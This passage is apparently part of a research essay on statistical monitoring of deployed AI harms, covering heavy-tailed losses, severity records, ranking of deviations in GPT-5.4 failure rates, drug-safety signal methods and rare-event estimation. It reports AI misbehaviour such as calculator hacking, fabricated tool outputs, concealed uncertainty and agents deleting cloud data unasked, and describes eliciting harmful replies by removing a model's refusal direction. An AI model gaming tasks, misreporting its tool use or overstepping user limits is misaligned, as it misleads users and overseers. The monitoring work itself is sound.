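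A developer who plans only for the worst case so far would also be badly unprepared for a worse one. If a new case from this distribution breaks the record, there is a 45% chance that it is at least twice as large as the old record, and on average it is about seven times as large.

Heavy tails also affect how to interpret a month with unusually high total harm. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) explains the principle of a single big jump. An unusually large total in heavy-tailed data is likely due to one enormous value, whereas in many light-tailed distributions it comes from several moderately high ones. If total harm doubles in a heavy-tailed system, reviewers should look for one extraordinary case before looking for a general worsening.

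Nobody has shown that harms from AI systems follow a heavy-tailed distribution. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues only that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if companies make little effort to control extreme risks. Computer security is probably the closest field with data. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) cites evidence of heavy tails in losses from data breaches and ransomware, but large cyber catastrophes have been too few to test the pattern directly. The study therefore assumes that small and large losses follow the same distribution. AI has an even shorter record of large losses, so a monitoring system should at least avoid summaries that work only if the tail is light.

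### Recording frequency and severity together

Separate tallies of how often each kind of failure happens and how severe failures are can hide which kinds are severe. Suppose one tally shows 900 invented citations and 100 wrong drug doses in a month, and another shows that 990 of these failures were mild and ten were severe. The severe failures could all be wrong doses, in which case one dose error in ten is severe, or all invented citations, in which case no dose error is. Nobody can tell which from the tallies. Kaplan and Garrick's definition avoids this problem because it treats risk as a set of triplets, each with a scenario, its probability and its consequence.

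Recording the severity of AI harms is harder than counting them, because most have no natural unit. Financial losses can be measured in dollars, but reviewers usually sort other harms into levels. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, for example, rates incidents from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) point out in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* that such levels rank cases, but the steps between them can't be assumed to be equal. An increase from level 4 to level 5 may be far worse than an increase from 1 to 2.

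Averages of severity levels can rank two systems either way, depending on the numbers assigned to the levels. Suppose one system has ten incidents at level 3, while another has eight at level 2 and two at level 5. The averages are 3 and 2.6, so the second system looks better. Now suppose each level is ten times as bad as the one below, so that levels 1 to 5 stand for 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The averages become 100 and 2,008, and the second system looks about 20 times worse. Both sets of numbers keep the levels in the same order, and the ratings alone give no reason to prefer one set over the other.

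Exceedance counts do not have this problem. The first system has no incidents at level 4 or above and the second has two, regardless of how the levels are numbered. In the tracker's ratings of direct financial harm, 1,166 of 1,498 incidents were at level 1 and only ten were at level 5. Those two counts are more informative than an average level would be.

More elaborate indices can also mislead. Giudici and colleagues use the counts to measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the severity levels. Environmental harm scores highest, evidently because nearly all its ratings are at one low level, even though it had the lowest severity scores in their simpler analysis. They caution that a high value does not in itself mean greater severity, which limits the index's use for setting priorities.

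Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, suggest a compromise in which assessors place both likelihood and severity in coarse bands, each covering perhaps a factor of ten. An average is then at least roughly meaningful, although the few cases in the top band will dominate it and assessors may disagree about which cases belong there.

### A minimum record

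A monitoring system needs only enough statistics to reconstruct the rough shape of the results later, when someone has a question that nobody thought of at the time. Five items seem hard to do without.

1. The sample size and selection rule. Ten severe cases mean one thing in a random sample of 100,000 and another in a sample of 1,000 suspicious sessions. If reviewers sampled some sessions more heavily, the record should contain both the raw counts and the weighted estimates.
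2. A fixed grid of quantiles, such as the 50th, 90th, 99th, 99.9th and 99.99th percentiles. A sensible rule is to report a quantile only if at least ten sampled cases lie beyond it, because a count of ten already has a standard error of about a third. The 99.9th percentile then needs 10,000 cases and the 99.99th needs 100,000.
3. Exceedance counts at fixed levels, for each failure type. The levels have to stay the same from one period to the next, or nobody can compare the counts. On an ordered scale, the natural choice is the number of cases at or above each level.
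4. The largest cases, kept whole. The 20 most severe conversations in each period, with the model version and the grader's notes, would let reviewers see what happened and grade the cases again if the instructions change. Privacy rules may limit who can read them and for how long.
5. All of this by subgroup and by period. Useful subgroups include the model version, language, product and kind of use.

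The last item means repeating the others for each subgroup and period, but the figures take up little space. Twenty subgroups and 52 weeks make 1,040 records a year, or about 21,000 figures if each record contains 20. Grading the sessions takes more work than storing the figures. A random sample of 100,000 sessions would include only about 1,000 from a subgroup with 1% of the traffic, too few for even the 99.9th percentile under the rule above. Developers can sample small subgroups more heavily or combine several periods.

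### Summarising very large streams

Exceedance counts from different periods or regions can be added together, but averaging quantiles can give the wrong answer. If the 99th percentile is 50 in a region with 1,000 sessions and 0 in a region with 99,000, the 99th percentile for both together may well be 0, not the average of 25.

Quantile sketches solve this problem. They are small data structures that approximate the distribution of a long stream of values without storing them all. One popular design is DDSketch, which Charles Masson, Jee Rim and Homin Lee published in 2019. It divides positive numbers into buckets and counts the values in each. The buckets widen in proportion to the values, so each estimate is accurate to within a chosen percentage. With a 1% error limit, about 460 buckets cover values from 0.01 to 100, however many values the stream contains. *UDDSketch* (2020) explains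 that the number of buckets can grow without limit, so a practical version caps it by merging buckets and guarantees accuracy only above a certain quantile. For harm scores, the accuracy is lost at the low end, where it matters least.

Other sketches control the error in a value's rank, its place in the order. An error of 1% of the whole stream would be useless for extremes, because in a billion turns it could misplace a score by ten million places. *Relative Error Streaming Quantiles* (2020) presents a sketch whose error shrinks towards one end of the distribution. If the error were 1% of the rank counted from the worst score, the sketch would place the 1,000th-worst score to within ten places. Merging these sketches preserves the error guarantee, so a developer can store one per subgroup per day and combine them to cover any longer period.

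Sketches reduce the storage needed for scores but not the work of grading. A developer who grades 100,000 sessions can keep every score in less than a megabyte and may not need a sketch. Sketches are more useful for measures that a computer can take on every turn with little computation, such as reply length, the number of tool calls or a classifier's risk score.

Fixed bins can hide a new failure. If the top bin is "10 or more", a case that scores 500 looks the same as one that scores 11. A scale with a ceiling has a similar effect. When Abhishek and colleagues expressed harm on a scale that stops at 1, 10 of their 11 models had tail averages between 0.96 and 1. On a scale without a ceiling, the same 10 ranged from 3.5 to 8.4. The top bin should therefore have no upper limit, and the exact values of the largest cases should be recorded beside it.

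A new failure of moderate severity can go unnoticed in a bin that already holds many cases. If a bin normally receives 40,000 cases a month, chance alone moves that count by about 200, so 30 cases of something new will not stand out. Splitting the bin by failure type helps only if the new cases get their own label. Kaplan and Garrick recommended adding an "other" category to every list of scenarios for those nobody had thought of. Graders can do the same, and even a handful of severe cases under "other" would be worth reading. However, if the grader gives a new failure a score of 0, no summary of the scores will reveal it.

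## Ranking deviations by size

A detailed monitoring record soon contains more figures than anyone can read. For example, 20 failure types, 25 topics, 10 languages and two products make 10,000 combinations. One way to decide what to read first is to list the deviations from largest to smallest.

### The procedure

1. Choose the slices. A slice is a part of the data that shares one or more labels, such as failure type, user group, topic or tool. Invented citations in legal questions would be one slice.
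2. Work out how many cases to expect in each slice. Besides a forecast or an earlier period, the rest of the data can serve as the baseline. If a failure occurs in 40 of every 100,000 turns overall, a slice of 5,000 turns should contain about two cases.
3. Subtract the expected number from the observed one.
4. Scale the difference, so that large and small slices can be compared.
5. Sort the slices and review them from the top, reading the conversations behind each deviation until the time for review runs out.

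These are ordinary statistical tools, but their combination is not an established, named method. Rao and colleagues describe validated methods for monitoring deployed AI as still nascent. The closest method comes from drug safety. *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery* (Norén, Hopstadius and Bate, 2011) compares observed with expected counts to search large health databases for patterns.

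Reviewers can use the list to decide what to read first, but it does not explain the deviations. A slice can rise because the model got worse, its users changed, the grader made mistakes or the expected value was wrong.

### GPT-5.4 under four measures of size

The scaling step matters a great deal. Williams and colleagues published forecast and observed rates for 20 failure types in GPT-5.4. They made the forecasts by replaying earlier conversations through the new model. The table gives the rates for eight of the 20 types, in cases per 100,000 turns. Bracketed numbers mark the top three of all 20 under each measure.

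| Failure type | Forecast | Observed | Gap | Ratio | Gap in standard errors | Severity-weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | +195.1 (1) | 2.5 | +18.6 (1) | +195 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | −92.2 (2) | 1.4 | −6.4 | −92 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | +33.5 (3) | 20.7 (1) | +13.8 (2) | +34 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | +26.9 | 1.7 | +5.1 | +269 (3) |
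| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | +21.5 | 3.0 (3) | +6.8 (3) | +215 |
| Claims of real-world experiences | 15.4 | 34.5 | +19.1 | 2.2 | +5.4 | +19 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 12.3 | +4.4 | 1.6 | +1.8 | +440 (1) |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | +3.3 | 3.5 (2) | +2.9 | +330 (2) |

The ratio is the larger rate divided by the smaller. The last two columns are new calculations from the published rates. The standard errors are based on assumed samples of about 200,000 simulated turns and 700,000 real ones, in line with the study's sample sizes, and the severity weights are invented.

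The absolute gap shows how many more or fewer cases occurred than expected. Over a billion turns, the gap for fabricated facts would amount to nearly two million extra cases, compared with 335,000 for calculator hacking. This measure suits a developer who wants to know the total burden of failures that are about equally bad, but common failures will nearly always rank first. Concealed uncertainty ranks second even though it was rarer than forecast. A decrease is worth checking because the grader may have stopped working, but most reviewers would sensibly read the increases first.

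The ratio is better for spotting a failure that is new or growing quickly. Williams and colleagues use it for most of their analysis because they care more about large multiplicative errors than absolute ones. But the ratio is unstable when there are few cases. For example, the extremism forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 corresponds to about two cases in the whole simulation. The ratio would have been about 6 with one case and about 2 with four.

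Dividing the gap by its standard error measures statistical surprise, or how hard the gap is to explain by chance. The formula used here is

gap in standard errors = (observed − forecast) / √(observed/7 + forecast/2)

where 7 and 2 are the two sample sizes in units of 100,000 turns. Emotional reliance and concealed uncertainty are almost tied under this formula, and another common version reverses them. For their formal tests, Williams and colleagues used a related score based on how improbable each forecast made the observed count.

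Surprise helps set aside gaps that may be noise, but it depends on sample size as well as the size of the gap. If people expect a failure rate of 300 per 100,000 and observe 305 per 100,000 in a sample of 100 million turns, the gap is about nine standard errors, yet the rate is less than 2% higher than expected. For this reason, Norén and colleagues call significance tests inadequate for finding substantial deviations.

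A chart can show both how large each error is and whether chance could explain it. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI plots the ratio errors of an earlier simulation against a funnel-shaped band. If the simulated and real rates were equal, about 90% of the errors would fall inside the band. Some did, but several fell outside and probably reflect real faults in the simulation.

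The severity-weighted gap multiplies each gap by a judgement of how bad one case is. The table uses a weight of 1 for dishonest or otherwise misaligned behaviour, 10 for most prohibited content and 100 for extremism, self-harm, violent wrongdoing and sexual content involving minors. This is the natural measure for deciding what to fix first, but the order depends heavily on the weights chosen, as it does with averages of severity levels. With weights of 1, 3 and 9, the top three would be fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and harassment. The gap for the category ranked first under the original weights is also less than two standard errors, so chance could have produced it.

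OpenAI uses levels rather than weights when it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. A monitor grades each case of misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. The system card focuses on level 3, which covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

Each measure suits a different purpose, so a developer might as well keep several lists and read the top entries of each. Calculator hacking is in the top three on every list here except the severity-weighted one.

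### The baseline changes the order too

GPT-5.4 misstated or invented the output of its tools in 206.8 of every 100,000 turns. The forecast was 198.2, so this failure ranks 19th of 20 types by the ratio between the two. However, the rate was 141.8 higher than the previous model's (GPT-5.2, at 65.0), the largest absolute change of any type.

Calculator hacking shows the opposite pattern. It was about 21 times as common as forecast but only about three times as common as under GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the forecasting error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real environment, which means that much of the deviation comes from a poor forecast. OpenAI acknowledges that occasional large errors of this kind make it harder to trust any big increase the simulation predicts.

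A developer can therefore use a list based on forecasts to find what it failed to anticipate, and a list based on the previous model to find what got worse. A developer who kept only the forecast list would have ranked lying about tools near the bottom in the month it tripled.

### Why the top of a long list misleads

The largest deviation in a long list will look impressive even if nothing has happened. If the deviations in 10,000 slices are pure noise with a bell-shaped distribution, the largest will be nearly 4 standard errors above zero on average. Any one slice has only about a 1 in 17,000 chance of a deviation that large. About 500 slices would pass the usual 5% test of significance.

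The problem is milder for short lists. OpenAI tests for differences between its simulations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 at the 10% significance level and states that it does not correct for multiple comparisons. If nothing had really changed, the test would still flag about two of 20 independent comparisons. This seems acceptable for a short list that people will examine anyway, but the same rule would flag about 1,000 of 10,000 slices.

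Ranking by size is much less reliable for rare failures, because their counts do not follow a bell curve. Suppose a developer divides a million turns into 10,000 slices of 100 turns each, and a failure occurs at the same rate everywhere, 10 per 100,000. The expected count is then 0.01 per slice, but about 100 slices will contain one failure by chance. Each of those slices will have 100 times the expected count, which is about 10 standard errors above it. They would fill the top 100 places on the list even though their underlying failure rate is the same as in every other slice.

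Three remedies help, and they correct different faults.

#### Controlling false discoveries

A p-value is the probability of a deviation at least as large as the observed one if chance alone were at work. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses p-values to limit the expected share of false alarms among the slices that reviewers flag. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then finds the last position k at which

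p-value in position k ≤ q × k / m

where m is the number of slices and q is the share of false alarms that the analyst will tolerate. The analyst flags everything up to that position.

With 10,000 slices and q set at 10%, the 50th-smallest p-value must be 0.0005 or lower. About five of 10,000 slices of pure noise would have p-values that low, and five is 10% of 50. If only one slice stands out, its p-value must be 0.00001 or lower, which corresponds to a deviation of about 4.4 standard errors.

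The method of calculating p-values has to suit the data. In the example with 100 turns per slice, a slice with one case has an exact p-value of about 0.01, which is far above the cut-off, but a normal approximation would give a p-value well below it. Slices can also overlap, so one burst of failures can appear under a topic, a language and a tool at once. The procedure still works with some kinds of overlap, but not all.

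The procedure accounts for chance but ignores the size of a deviation, so a tiny change in a huge slice can pass. It works best as a filter before the ranking.

#### Shrinking estimates from small samples

Shrinkage pulls a ratio towards 1 when there is little evidence behind it. Norén and colleagues add half a case to both counts:

shrunken ratio = (observed + ½) / (expected + ½)

A slice with one case where 0.01 was expected has a raw ratio of 100 but a shrunken ratio of only 2.9. A slice with a thousand cases where 10 were expected has the same raw ratio, but its shrunken ratio is 95. Shrinkage correctly ranks the second slice far above the first.

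Empirical Bayes methods replace the two halves with numbers estimated from the data. If nearly all slices have ratios close to 1, extreme ratios are usually noise, so the method shrinks them more strongly toward 1. If the ratios truly vary a lot, it shrinks them less.

The shrinkage formula treats the expected count as exact, so it would barely change the ratio for extremism in GPT-5.4, even though that forecast rested on about two cases. It also lowers the rank of a slice with a single case, even when that case is the first sign of something new. A developer who shrinks the ratios should read the most severe cases separately, whatever their slice's rank. Fitting a curve to the largest values is a different technique, used to estimate failures rarer than any yet seen.

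#### Confirming on fresh data

The most reliable way to guard against chance results is to rank the slices on one set of data and test the top-ranked ones on another. A developer could randomly split users into two halves, rank all 10,000 slices in one half, and check only the top 20 in the other. Splitting by user is safer than splitting by turn because failures in the same conversation are often related.

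Only 20 tests remain in the second half, so each p-value has to be under 0.0025 to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, compared with 0.000005 for 10,000 tests. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of each deviation's size. Slices reach the top of the ranking partly through luck, so their deviations tend to shrink when measured again, and deviations that were due to luck alone will average zero.

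The drawback is that each half contains fewer cases. If a failure has occurred only four times, a split leaves about two in each half. Developers can often draw another sample of the suspicious slice from the stored logs instead, an option that many other fields lack.

Fresh data do not correct a grader's systematic errors. A grader that mistakes stage directions for claims about having a body will do so again in the second half. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.6 system card that its judge for fabricated facts, the category with the largest absolute gap for GPT-5.4, is known to be less precise. Someone still has to read the conversations before concluding that the model has changed.

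### What drug safety does

Drug safety has the longest-running practice of this kind. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects after a drug goes on sale, and regulators search the reports for combinations of drug and reaction that appear unusually often. A combination that deserves investigation is called a signal.

The regulators face the denominator problem already familiar from AI incident databases, because the reports do not show how many people took each drug. Disproportionality analysis gets around this by comparing reports with other reports. It asks whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than of the reports for all the others. Here is an invented example with a million reports:

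| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 12 | b = 1,988 |
| All other drugs | c = 2,988 | d = 995,012 |

Liver injury appears in 3,000 of the million reports, or 0.3%. Drug X has 2,000 reports, so about six of them should mention liver injury, but 12 do. The reporting odds ratio is

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c) = (12 × 995,012) / (1,988 × 2,988) ≈ 2.0

Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.6. *Neurological adverse events of ROS1 inhibitors for non-small cell lung cancer*, a typical screen of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration, counts a signal under this measure if there are at least three cases and the lower end of the interval is above 1, so Drug X would qualify.

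Empirical Bayes scores shrink the ratio of observed to expected reports, which is 12/6 for Drug X. William DuMouchel developed the best-known version. Under the simple half-case formula, Drug X's ratio would fall only from 2.0 to 1.9, whereas the ratio for a pair with three reports where 0.1 were expected would fall from 30 to 5.8. A formula called an empirical Bayes score may not shrink the ratio at all. The one printed in *Pharmacovigilance study on old drugs repurposed for rare diseases across different indications* is just the raw ratio.

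The choice between these drug-safety statistics seems to matter less than one might expect. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* summarises research by a European consortium, which concluded that organisations can choose a statistic mainly for convenience and should set the threshold according to how early they want warnings and how many they can review. This is consistent with the GPT-5.4 table, because the drug-safety statistics are all variants of a ratio and so give similar orders, while an absolute gap measures something different.

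### The record in drug safety

Decent evidence suggests that the method gives early warnings. *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (EMA, 2010), a study for the European Medicines Agency, applied a disproportionality screen to past investigations of suspected side effects. The cases came from September 2003 to March 2007 (Macdonald, 2010, *EVPM speeds adverse event detection in some cases, study*). The screen would have detected 217 of them earlier than the methods in use at the time, by 2.45 years on average. It would not have detected the other 188 earlier, and the researchers found no clear explanation for 77 of those. EMA recommends the screen as an addition to the established methods, not as a replacement.

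Two and a half years is a long time when people are taking a harmful drug. However, a retrospective test measures only how early the screen would have flagged problems that somebody eventually investigated. It gives little indication of how much time reviewers would have spent on the screen's other flags.

Reviewing flagged deviations can take a lot of work. *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) describes screening at the centre in Uppsala, Sweden, that analyses drug reports for the World Health Organization. Between 2009 and 2013, its staff reviewed 1,592 pairs of drug and reaction that disproportionality analysis had flagged, and 19 of them, about one in 84, became signals.

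The centre then switched to vigiRank, a score that combines disproportionality with the quality of the reports. A pair ranks higher if its reports are complete and recent, include written accounts and come from several countries. Staff started with the highest-scoring pairs and found six signals in 194 reviews, or one for every 32. A pair with disproportionality alone scores 0.023, which is below the lowest score among the reviewed pairs, 0.061.

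This was not a controlled experiment, since the centre changed its staff and working methods at about the same time. It had also previously reviewed pairs as they crossed a threshold instead of working down a ranked list, and six signals is a small sample. Still, the idea transfers easily to AI. A deviation backed by full transcripts from many unrelated users in several products should rank above an equal deviation from one user's repeated attempts.

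A signal doesn't prove harm either. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) looked for follow-up studies of 56 suspected new side effects that researchers had published on the basis of disproportionality, and found none that confirmed any of them. Some may well be real, since hardly anyone seems to have checked. But the databases are public and a calculation takes seconds, so a researcher can run hundreds of comparisons and publish the ones that look significant. Patients' other illnesses and medicines can also make a drug appear linked to a side effect it doesn't cause.

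Attention to a drug also distorts the counts. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists news coverage and regulatory action among the reasons the share of true signals falls as a drug ages. It also reports that no scoring method consistently outperformed the others across databases.

### What fails to carry over to AI

A developer with its own logs does not need disproportionality for most purposes, because it knows how many turns took place and can compute rates directly. The method is more useful to outsiders who have only incident reports. They could ask, for example, whether privacy failures make up an unusual share of the reports about one company's products.

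Logs do not necessarily work better than drug reports. Their nearest medical equivalent is electronic health records, which include patients who had no problem, and these records have produced modest results so far. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* describes a pilot study in which reviewers examined around 500 statistical signals from British records and closed more than 400 at the first check. Three recent studies by the US Food and Drug Administration found no new signals. Having a denominator removes one source of error, but most deviations still have ordinary explanations.

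A bigger difference is that models change faster than drugs. A drug's chemistry stays the same for decades, so reports about it can accumulate. Williams and colleagues' data cover four successive models in under eight months, and developers also change a model's instructions between releases. A screen that needs years of reports would often produce a result only after people had stopped using the model.

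Drug safety also has a standard vocabulary of reactions, which lets regulators combine reports from many countries. AI has no equivalent, and Rao and colleagues describe common terminology as still nascent. If one company records a failure as "invented source" and another as "fabricated facts", nobody can add their counts, and a new failure may be split across several categories, each too small to stand out.

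The comparison group is also weaker for language models than for drugs. Thousands of drugs with different chemistry provide a reasonable background for judging any one of them. There are far fewer leading language models, and they are similar in design and training. If they all start to flatter users more, comparing one with the rest will not show the increase.

AI developers have a large advantage over drug regulators because they can run experiments on past cases, whereas nobody can repeat a patient's week without the drug. A developer can replay the conversations in a suspicious slice with the old model and the new one, or with and without a tool, and see whether the failure depends on the change. Replays are imperfect, as the calculator hacking forecast showed, but they could help developers find the cause of many signals in days, when similar signals would take a drug regulator years.

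### Only what someone chose to measure

One objection to ranking is that it finds deviations only in measures somebody chose to compute, while unanticipated risks are the ones nobody thought to measure. This objection is largely right for a failure type missing from the list, as calculator hacking was when GPT-5.1 came out.

The objection is weaker where the parts are known and only their combination is new. The screen checks every pair of coded drugs and reactions, so it can flag a possible link between a drug and liver damage even if no regulator suspected one. Similarly, a developer that labels failure types, topics, languages and tools can discover that invented citations have become common in one language without anyone asking about that language.

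Developers can also rank measures that do not describe failures, such as tool calls per turn, reply length, or how often users repeat a question. A jump in browser use on mathematical questions might have led someone to calculator hacking before it had a name, though nobody appears to have tested this. These measures also change for harmless reasons, such as a redesigned search feature, so they would add many false leads to the list.

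Even a very broad set of measures would miss some failures. If a model gives subtly wrong advice in a response of normal length, without using tools, and the user is satisfied, none of the counts change. To find such a failure, a person or a model has to read conversations without a fixed list of things to look for.

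## Estimating failures rarer than any yet seen

A failure can't be ranked until it appears in the sample. If graders find no cases in 100,000 randomly chosen turns, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 100,000 (with 95% confidence). Counting alone can narrow that range only with a larger sample. Some newer methods can estimate rarer failures by measuring how close the model comes to failing, or by making the failure artificially common and then correcting the estimate.

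### From near misses to a forecast

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 99 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A developer can estimate this probability by sending the query many times and counting how often the behaviour appears. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, the developer can calculate the probability directly from those the model assigns to each word. A query with an elicitation probability of 1% is much closer to failure than a query with a probability of one in a billion, although a single reply to each would probably look equally safe.

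The more queries a model receives, the higher the largest elicitation probability among them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that this growth is often regular enough to forecast. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

A probability of one in a billion has a score of about −3.0, 1% has −1.5, 50% has 0.4 and 99% has 4.6. Because the score has no upper limit, a line through the scores can keep rising without predicting a probability above 100%. The forecast then has four steps.

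1. Estimate the elicitation probability of every query in a test set and convert it to a score.
2. Keep the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, about 1 query in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about 1 in 100 reaches the tenth-highest.
3. Fit a straight line to those ten points: log(share of queries at or above the score) = a × score + b, where a is negative.
4. Extend the line to the n queries expected in deployment: forecast score = −(log n + b) / a.

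In an invented example with two points instead of ten, the score is −2.0 at 1 in 100 and −1.5 at 1 in 1,000, so each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to the score.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 (measured) | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 (measured) | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 (forecast) | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 (forecast) | 19% |

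The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries would fail about one time in five, even though a developer who tested 1,000 queries and saw no failure might conclude that the model was safe. The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the second score had been −1.6 instead of −1.5, the forecast would be 11%, and with −1.4 it would be 29%.

The 19% applies to a single query and is not the failure rate. If the same line described all queries, the average elicitation probability would be about 6 per 100,000, and more than a third of that would come from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000. Many small probabilities can also add up to a high chance of at least one failure. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk and the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%.

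The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three limiting forms. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line in step 3. Jones and colleagues expect this form partly by analogy with training, where a model's error falls predictably as developers use more computing power. Trying more queries is, like training, a kind of search, so its best result might improve in a similar way. The analogy makes the line worth trying but doesn't prove that it holds.

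### The 2025 results

In tests published in February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both were to answer each query with a specific harmful sentence. To simulate a release, they used a small random set of queries to forecast the highest such probability in a much larger set, then compared the forecast with the actual highest.

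When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. The comparison method, which fits a log-normal distribution to the scores of all the queries instead of only the ten highest, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates give false reassurance. The log-normal method probably did worse because ordinary queries, which make up nearly all of its data, are a poor guide to the extreme ones.

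Although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, itself a wide margin, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were typically wrong by a factor of at least 3,000. Most of these larger errors must have involved tiny probabilities, since the average gap between forecast and true probability was under two percentage points.

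The most useful test for a release decision used sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku rather than one fixed sentence. In some cases, no test query had an elicitation probability above 50%, but a query in the larger set did. The forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

Jones and colleagues forecast only for sets up to about a thousand times as large as the test, because they also had to measure the larger set. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries. The ten highest scores from 1,000 queries cover only one factor of ten, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the line would have to stay straight for six more factors of ten to reach 1 in a billion. Nobody has checked a forecast that far out.

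The paper also proposes using the method after release. A developer would track the highest elicitation probability seen so far in live traffic and forecast how long the deployment could continue at low risk. In the example above, the highest probability would reach 50% after about 5 million queries, so the developer would have some time to act. The forecast would draw on real traffic instead of a test set and would improve as queries arrived. The main obstacle is the computation required, because 500 replies to each of 100,000 queries would mean generating 50 million extra replies. The developer could reduce that number by stopping early on queries that are clearly not among the worst.

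### Sampling from a less safe model

A developer can also estimate a small probability directly by importance sampling, which means drawing samples from a distribution where the failure is common and weighting each sample to correct for this. The idea is the same as reviewing suspicious turns more heavily, except that the developer generates the cases instead of choosing them from logs.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate how often a random input makes a very small model choose a particular next word or word fragment. Wu and Hilton used about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling, which favoured inputs likely to produce the target, gave the best estimates, followed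 by extrapolating from the model's internal values. Both were better than plain random sampling.

The second-best method may still prove useful, because importance sampling works only if the search finds some examples of the failure. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

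Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole replies. For a fixed query, they sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model. They make this version by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusing, then partly removing it. Each harmful reply receives a weight:

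weight = probability of the reply under the original model / its probability under the less safe model

Suppose the less safe model produces 50 harmful replies in 500 samples, and each reply is 1,000 times as likely under that model as under the original. Each then has a weight of 0.001, and the estimated rate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful reply.

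In practice, the weights vary from reply to reply, and the estimate becomes unstable if they vary too much. Angell and colleagues therefore search for a version of the model that fails often but is otherwise close to the original. Their method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and gave matching estimates. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

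They also show that checking one reply per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely reply to each. When they sampled 10,000 random replies to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. Rewording a request also changed the risk. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% when another model reworded it, with no attempt at a jailbreak. An accurate estimate for one query is therefore a poor guide to the risk from everyone who might ask something similar.

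For that wider risk, Angell and colleagues used estimates from 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test, since both parts probably contained rewordings of the same requests. Their estimates could also replace the fixed sentences in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests combining its own estimator with the forecasts in this way.

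*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of much rarer events than earlier work did. Its method retrains the model to make the failure more likely, and needs no examples of the failure to start. For simple events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, such as the appearance of a particular word, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even including retraining. The models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, because checking such estimates takes an enormous number of samples.

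Importance sampling can give a wrong estimate without any obvious sign. If the altered model nearly always fails in one way, other ways of failing may never appear in the sample, even if they are more common in the original model. The estimate will then usually be too low, though the weights of the observed cases may look stable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that observed weights cannot show whether the sample has covered every way the failure can happen.

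### Working up to severe cases

All these ways of altering a model or calculating the weights need access to the model's internals, or at least to the probabilities it assigns to words. RareTrap, the method Eshra and colleagues used to estimate extreme replies, needs only prompts and replies. It reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones.

A test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how the procedure works. The goal was to estimate the probability that a random prompt would lead to a reply of at least 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

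1. They sent 1,000 random prompts and kept the 10% with the longest replies, which were all at least 492 tokens long.
2. They made small random changes to those prompts, keeping a change only if the new reply was also at least 492 tokens long, until they had 1,000 prompts again.
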